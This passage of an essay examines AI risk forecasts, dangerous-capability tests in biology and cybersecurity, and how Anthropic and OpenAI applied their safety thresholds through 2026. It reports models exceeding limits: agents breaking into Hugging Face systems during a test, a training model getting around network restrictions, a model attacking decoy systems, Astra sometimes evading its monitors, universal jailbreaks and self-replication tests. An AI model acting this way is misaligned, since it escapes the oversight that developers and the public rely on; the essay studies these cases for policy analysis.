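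The 2023 study shows the opposite mismatch. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered them when governments began paying attention. People seem to be poor judges of what will change their minds, so those who agree on a threshold today may still disagree about the risk when a model reaches it. A rule can nevertheless require safeguards from people who remain unconvinced.

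Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a laboratory trial that tested whether language models helped novices with biology tasks. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with access to the models to complete the core tasks, but about 5 percent did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, thirty did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

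The forecasts also moved closer together. The middle half ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent in the first survey, a 200-fold difference, and covered a notably narrower range in the second. This is some of the best evidence that results can reduce disagreement, and the convergence followed a reassuring result, as the Bayesian example would suggest. However, the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well as the trial's results, so some may have been responding to the group rather than the evidence.

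If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with a model's help and 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of annual outbreak risk would rise only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift might well cross a threshold under a conditional commitment, but these forecasters thought it would only about double the risk. Some of the remaining disagreement would then be about whether a risk of 0.7 percent a year justifies expensive safeguards, and a trial of novices can't settle that.

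### Faster progress and the 2026 panel

The institute also runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

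Progress on tests soon overtook some of the panel's predictions. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on a difficult programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter noted that this score meant solving five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but progress on so few problems can look more sudden than it was.

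The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers collected between April and May 2026 with answers to the same question nine months earlier. The question was about AI's likely impact by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale on which credit cards score about 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened.

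Experts and superforecasters became somewhat more impressed by AI, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. The survey can't establish that benchmark results were the reason. Most individuals also changed little, with 74 percent staying within one point of their earlier forecast. The scale doesn't measure expected harm, and 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

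It is harder to say whether timelines moved, because the Forecasting Research Institute gave no earlier answers to the same question. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median expert expected agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Respondents were also predicting their colleagues' opinion, which may lag behind the technology. In a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks it for revising its original report after critics objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

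Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster progress, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. The institute's spring results included no new estimate of catastrophic risk, so they don't show whether the year's rapid progress made the panel more worried.

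## Experiments on dangerous capabilities and what they settled

Forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk just after learning of a trial in which novices using AI models did badly at laboratory work. But a model had already outscored virologists on a written test, so sceptics and pessimists can each cite accurate evidence for their view.

### Written tests in biology

SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of about 300 questions on how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own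 specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by someone who helped run the later laboratory trial.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and developers don't always run the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers only the text questions, omitting the 172 of 279 that need images. A good score on the text questions is little evidence that a model can recognise a failed experiment from a photograph.

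The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, got similar results with its own private questions. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts with doctorates scored 38 percent on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60 percent higher. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored nearly twice as well as the experts.

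A sceptic and a pessimist can both accept that models answer written questions better than most experts do. But a capability threshold usually concerns what a person could do with the model's help, and testing that requires human participants.

### Uplift on paper

The first experiments with people gave sceptics some support. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly over the internet alone, by an amount small enough to be chance. RAND compared attack plans people wrote with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable they were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, covers both studies alongside more recent work, which is less reassuring.

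Anthropic ran longer trials with novices when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials showed notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for being extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants in some cases. With so few people, one unusually able participant can change the result, so a sceptic can reasonably ask for a bigger sample. A pessimist may still think a hint of uplift is enough reason for precautions.

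AISI had people without a scientific background write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher for those with a model than for those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in the success rate. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the same ratio would mean that about 54 percent of the model group did.

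Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each, under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

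The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the virology test, novices using models scored 28 percent, above the experts but far below the best models alone. The novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, even when they only had to select the right answers.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Most of them worked at Active Site, a nonprofit also based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day, without human guidance, on five tasks that together stood in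 for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had registered this outcome in advance, so nobody could choose a more favorable one afterwards, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

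With so few completions, though, the main result is fragile. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

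The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI made people less successful, and the high end would mean a substantial benefit. A sceptic can point out that the interval includes no effect and probably rules out anything above 2.6. A pessimist can answer that a doubling also fits the data.

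There were other signs that the models helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the model group reached the step. Anyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent and this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

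Both sides could still learn something from the trial. The METR post describes novices' basic ability as a major point of disagreement beforehand. The trial provided a figure for it, which people can use for comparison if a later trial shows models raising success by, for example, 15 percentage points.

### Why knowledge tests and laboratory work point different ways

One explanation is that novices can't tell good advice from bad. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A beginner in a lab may not know which details to mention, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

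Another is that much laboratory skill is what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is physical and hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image. But heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped much. AISI, by contrast, reports that in its internal studies novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, so a sceptic has little reason to change their mind.

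Better models may not help novices much if the obstacle is hands-on skill, but they probably will if the trouble was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The reanalysis focused on one task in which people first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer.

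Under the original scoring, 56 people in the model group chose correctly and 12 of them, about 21 percent, finished the task. That made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, including wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked, and the 12 who finished were 41 percent of those 29. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the people with the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people.

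Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns against relying on inexperience for security, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. A harm sceptic can point out that participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret, set up equipment or join the separate tasks into one project. The harmless virus was also one that scientists generally consider easier to make than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The sceptic could still make this argument even if participants in such a trial did much better.

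### Trials that are out of date when they appear

The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026. Four new leading models launched during the trial. According to the METR post, the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by late 2026. The September review still relied on this one, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as future work. So the best physical evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced several times. A timing sceptic who cites it is right about mid-2025, but the trial doesn't show whether models have gained the capability since.

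Written tests are quick enough to run on every model, but now that models beat experts on them, the scores don't settle whether many models are dangerous. The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean. Between trials, developers might have to accept a few months of higher risk. The post considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards, which is impossible once the weights are public. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, which is the early spending that optimists have most reason to resent.

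### Simulated attacks on computer networks

In cybersecurity, testers can let the model attempt an entire attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

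Three completions in ten attempts show that the model can carry out the attack, but its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In the laboratory trial, four people with models finished the core tasks, but so did five people without them, so the four completions alone didn't show that the models had helped. An estimate of uplift depends on who is in each group, how well they use the model and how large the groups are. Mythos Preview got through the network without human help, so AISI didn't need a control group to know that the model had carried out the attack.

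AISI can also repeat the test quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned then against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts. In May, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

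The pace surprised AISI as well. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

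People still disagreed about what the April result meant. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, presented it as alarming. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasised that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Both readings fit AISI's account. The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access.

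This argument is narrower than the one over biology. Both sides accept that the model finished the attack, and testers can investigate the remaining question about defended networks. AISI plans to add active monitoring and responses to its simulations.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI also tests whether models could copy themselves and keep running without permission. Its RepliBench tests cover separate parts of this task, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

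A pessimist will notice the rise, but these tests, like the simple weapons tests, are mainly useful for ruling out danger. AISI says a model that succeeded on all the parts might still be unable to replicate from start to finish. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and some use simulated banks and cloud providers.

A real attempt would also require the model to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four only about 13 percent of the time. The 2025 models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and at that time it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

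These scores don't settle the question about replication from the 2023 forecasting study. A sceptic and a pessimist can agree that the component tasks are getting easier for models and still disagree about how far away full replication is.

### Safeguards and harm

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial on models with the safety classifiers switched off, so it didn't test safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6 percent of their participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be put to harmful use. This gives some reason to doubt that a model's refusals will stop a determined novice, although the participants' reports don't establish that the information would have been enough to cause harm.

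AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system whose safeguards they tested. For biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Optimists can cite this roughly fortyfold increase as progress, while pessimists can point out that the second model's safeguards still failed. AISI expected novices to need far longer than its experts. It also found that safeguards were much weaker outside biology, and weaker still for models with public weights.

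None of these experiments measured how many people would want to use the capability. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks, says terrorism is rare because most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks people with the motive usually lack the skill, and he fears that AI will give it to them. He thinks there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would do it sooner or later. A laboratory trial can measure skill but not motive, because its participants are volunteers who have agreed to make something harmless.

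## What happened when developers reached their thresholds

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have conclusive experimental results. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have made several of these decisions under their own frameworks, and each is a small-scale trial of the compromise. If METR and Karnofsky were right, people should broadly agree on what the models' test results show, the promised safeguards should follow, and both optimists and pessimists should be able to accept the outcome.

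### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It released all its early models at the second level, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined that the model needed this level. But Anthropic could no longer rule that out, because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the main tests.

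The policy required the higher level both for models that reached the threshold and for models that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could therefore apply the higher level to Opus 4 without showing that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready because it had started early. When it released Sonnet 3.7, it warned that a model in the near future might need them. It added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and staff could notice the traffic. Anthropic designed the security controls mainly to protect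 against sophisticated attackers without state backing.

So the pessimist got protection on the day of release, while the optimist had to accept a moderate amount of extra computing and some wrongly blocked requests. But nobody had settled whether the model was dangerous, and Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The commenter agreed that Anthropic had changed an earlier commitment, but asked whether this difference meant that it had not technically broken one.

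### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. The company must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was preparing for models with High capability in biology, and in July it rated a model High in that area as a precaution. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

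A precautionary rating lets a developer add safeguards without first showing that the model is dangerous. However, outsiders can't learn much from it. Sceptics and pessimists can both say that OpenAI never proved them wrong about whether the model was dangerous. In Karnofsky's original example, a model reached a tripwire, but in all three of these cases the developer acted because it wasn't sure whether the model had reached one.

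### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause if the next level of safeguards wasn't ready.

The promise had always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the old commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise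 was binding.

Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals didn't match them. The new policy starts with more modest safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

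To compensate, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the risk from other companies, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version.

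### Karnofsky and the grey zone

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for this change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. His goals included creating urgency, getting companies to try out practices that regulators could later require, and building agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky's main argument draws on the Opus 4 decision. More than nine months after adding the ASL-3 safeguards, and after considerable work that included a randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks he was mistaken to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk, but late enough that a campaign for global action might succeed.

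This is a problem for the whole compromise, because a threshold must trigger early enough to protect people and on evidence strong enough to change an optimist's mind. A wider safety margin protects people better, but it means the threshold triggers on less convincing evidence. Because the safeguards for Opus 4 came early, they gave optimists little reason to worry more.

Karnofsky expects companies to remain in the grey zone for a long time. He thinks Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" if it paused there, and companies not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that using the old escape clause would have alarmed anyone. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has written a private document about them, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a sound commitment.

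The next level of safeguards also looked unattainable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

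Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive not to declare that its models had reached these thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He has an interest in defending the company, but his admission that he felt this pressure is easier to believe because it doesn't help the company's reputation.

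### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear but partial success. He believes that without a very similar policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required them. Many other people, most of whom had other priorities, then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and partner companies that offered the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

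The record on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, but staff disagreed about what the standard required. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting weights distracted from less glamorous improvements. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He thinks most of the policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that its leaders had publicly committed to a goal. If he is right, the company loses little by dropping the threat of a pause. But Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards while that threat was still in the policy, so that work can't show how hard staff would have worked without it, and the Roadmap will be a better test.

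One critic replied that the safeguards hadn't achieved much, because about ten hours of work could jailbreak almost any model, and someone serious about building a biological weapon would spend far longer on the rest of the project. Another commenter objected that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, while Anthropic's claims for the classifiers covered only biological ones. A member of the team behind the example agreed that they had missed this limit. The team had later got past the biological safeguards too, in about 40 person-hours. They reported the method, and a patch followed. This suggests that the safeguards made misuse harder, but skilled people could still get past them.

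### Whether outsiders accepted the change

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They thought that without the pause promise, Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. By pausing, Anthropic would have shown the world that it considered the danger serious. They doubted that people would react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway.

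Even so, they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. In their view, keeping the promise would have meant either falling behind or relying on the escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly. But they thought that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

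The commenters under Karnofsky's post were angrier. The critic who had questioned the jailbreak safeguards said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and cited an earlier exchange with Hubinger as an example. Hubinger replied that he had only been disputing a claim that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He said that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question.

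The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then invokes its right to amend the promise and shares them all. The analogy fits the experience of people who relied on what employees told them, but it is less fair to Karnofsky, who had publicly discussed escape clauses since 2024. The critic acknowledged that Karnofsky's own comments had been consistent.

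Hubinger's plan had relied on governments turning these policies into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely and thought people should have less faith in the approach.

The critic thought AI safety supporters should give up on conditional commitments and campaign for immediate limits. The critic argued that no company or country had really signed up to the idea, and that no clear tests existed to trigger the commitments: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." Another commenter, who had earlier been more hopeful about these policies, admitted that the critic's view had held up better.

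The critic's conclusion was too broad. Several companies had published thresholds, and Anthropic had built the ASL-3 safeguards to meet one. The critic had a stronger case about commitments to stop work, since no company had yet paused because a model reached a threshold, although OpenAI paused for that reason less than six months later.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security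 requirements.

This time, more testing resolved the developer's uncertainty. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a public test, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. In expert-led assessments, Astra also used flaws it had discovered itself to break through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system. A working attack is harder to dismiss than a good score on a written biology test. But OpenAI ran this assessment itself, so outsiders still had to trust its account.

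OpenAI quickly put the promised safeguards in place. It restricted what Astra could reach on its networks, monitored all its work with tools and trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also used decoy targets to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

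OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people doing defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over this written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes could. A pessimist might therefore question whether less than four weeks of preparation was enough.

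Optimists could also object to the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. But in this case OpenAI had direct evidence of the capability, so people who doubted that dangerous capabilities would arrive soon had less reason to call the spending premature.

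The outcome also depended on which developer's thresholds applied. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February, so the same test results would not clearly have crossed a threshold under that policy.

### Thresholds or incidents

OpenAI paused or delayed work several times between July and September 2026, but only partly because of its thresholds. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped some research, weeks before it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown that followed.

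Several of these decisions concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Decision in 2026 | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or use tools with internet access (July) | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements (7 August) | Possible Critical capability |
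| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Both the incident and the evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI delays its largest reinforcement learning run (until 28 August) | Both, plus the need for more evidence of safe behaviour |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models (September) | A second incident |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
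| Anthropic delays the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks | Unrelated to any incident, according to Anthropic |

The second incident happened on 20 September, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, says the resulting pause lasted 11 days.

The last two decisions in the table are harder to classify. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards, but doesn't say the model had crossed a new threshold. OpenAI had tightened those standards after the July incident, so the incident may have contributed indirectly. In a statement reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said its own delay wasn't due to an incident, but didn't attribute it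 to a threshold.

The July incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the models involved were below the level at which the framework explicitly requires safeguards against severe harm during development. OpenAI believes the safeguards it then used on its public products would have prevented the incident. But it was not applying them to all its research, and its monitoring did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools.

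A pessimist would see this as a trigger that came too late, because the models could already cause harm outside the company while their developer was still testing them. An optimist can answer that the damage was limited and that the company stopped work and repaired its systems. This was a stronger response than the collective shrug Yudkowsky and Soares had described. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls, so the first round of repairs was not enough.

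### After the training pauses

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after its own agents tried to break out of the restricted systems and helped it find more flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

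OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. These checks apply whether or not the model has reached a named threshold. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI had moved closer to permanent safeguards.

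Outsiders wanted more than OpenAI's word that it had fixed the problems. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also agreed that month to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but complained that they got less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees.

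On 30 November, OpenAI proposed new conditional commitments for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would have to show they could reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind competitors. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February to explain why it would no longer promise to pause alone.

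The proposed levels would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Perplexity tracks general ability, whereas the original commitments named a specific danger, such as helping a novice build a weapon. Agreeing to safeguards against that danger therefore doesn't commit a timing sceptic to holding back every model that gets better at predicting text.

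## How the dispute moved into threshold wording and the adequacy of safeguards

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Each company would set its own thresholds, though it was expected to explain how it chose them and to take advice from outsiders such as its home government. Optimists and pessimists could both welcome the pledge because neither had to say how much risk was too much.

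Developers had to be more specific in their own frameworks. The disagreements that the pledge avoided now appear there as arguments over particular words.

### Three sets of thresholds

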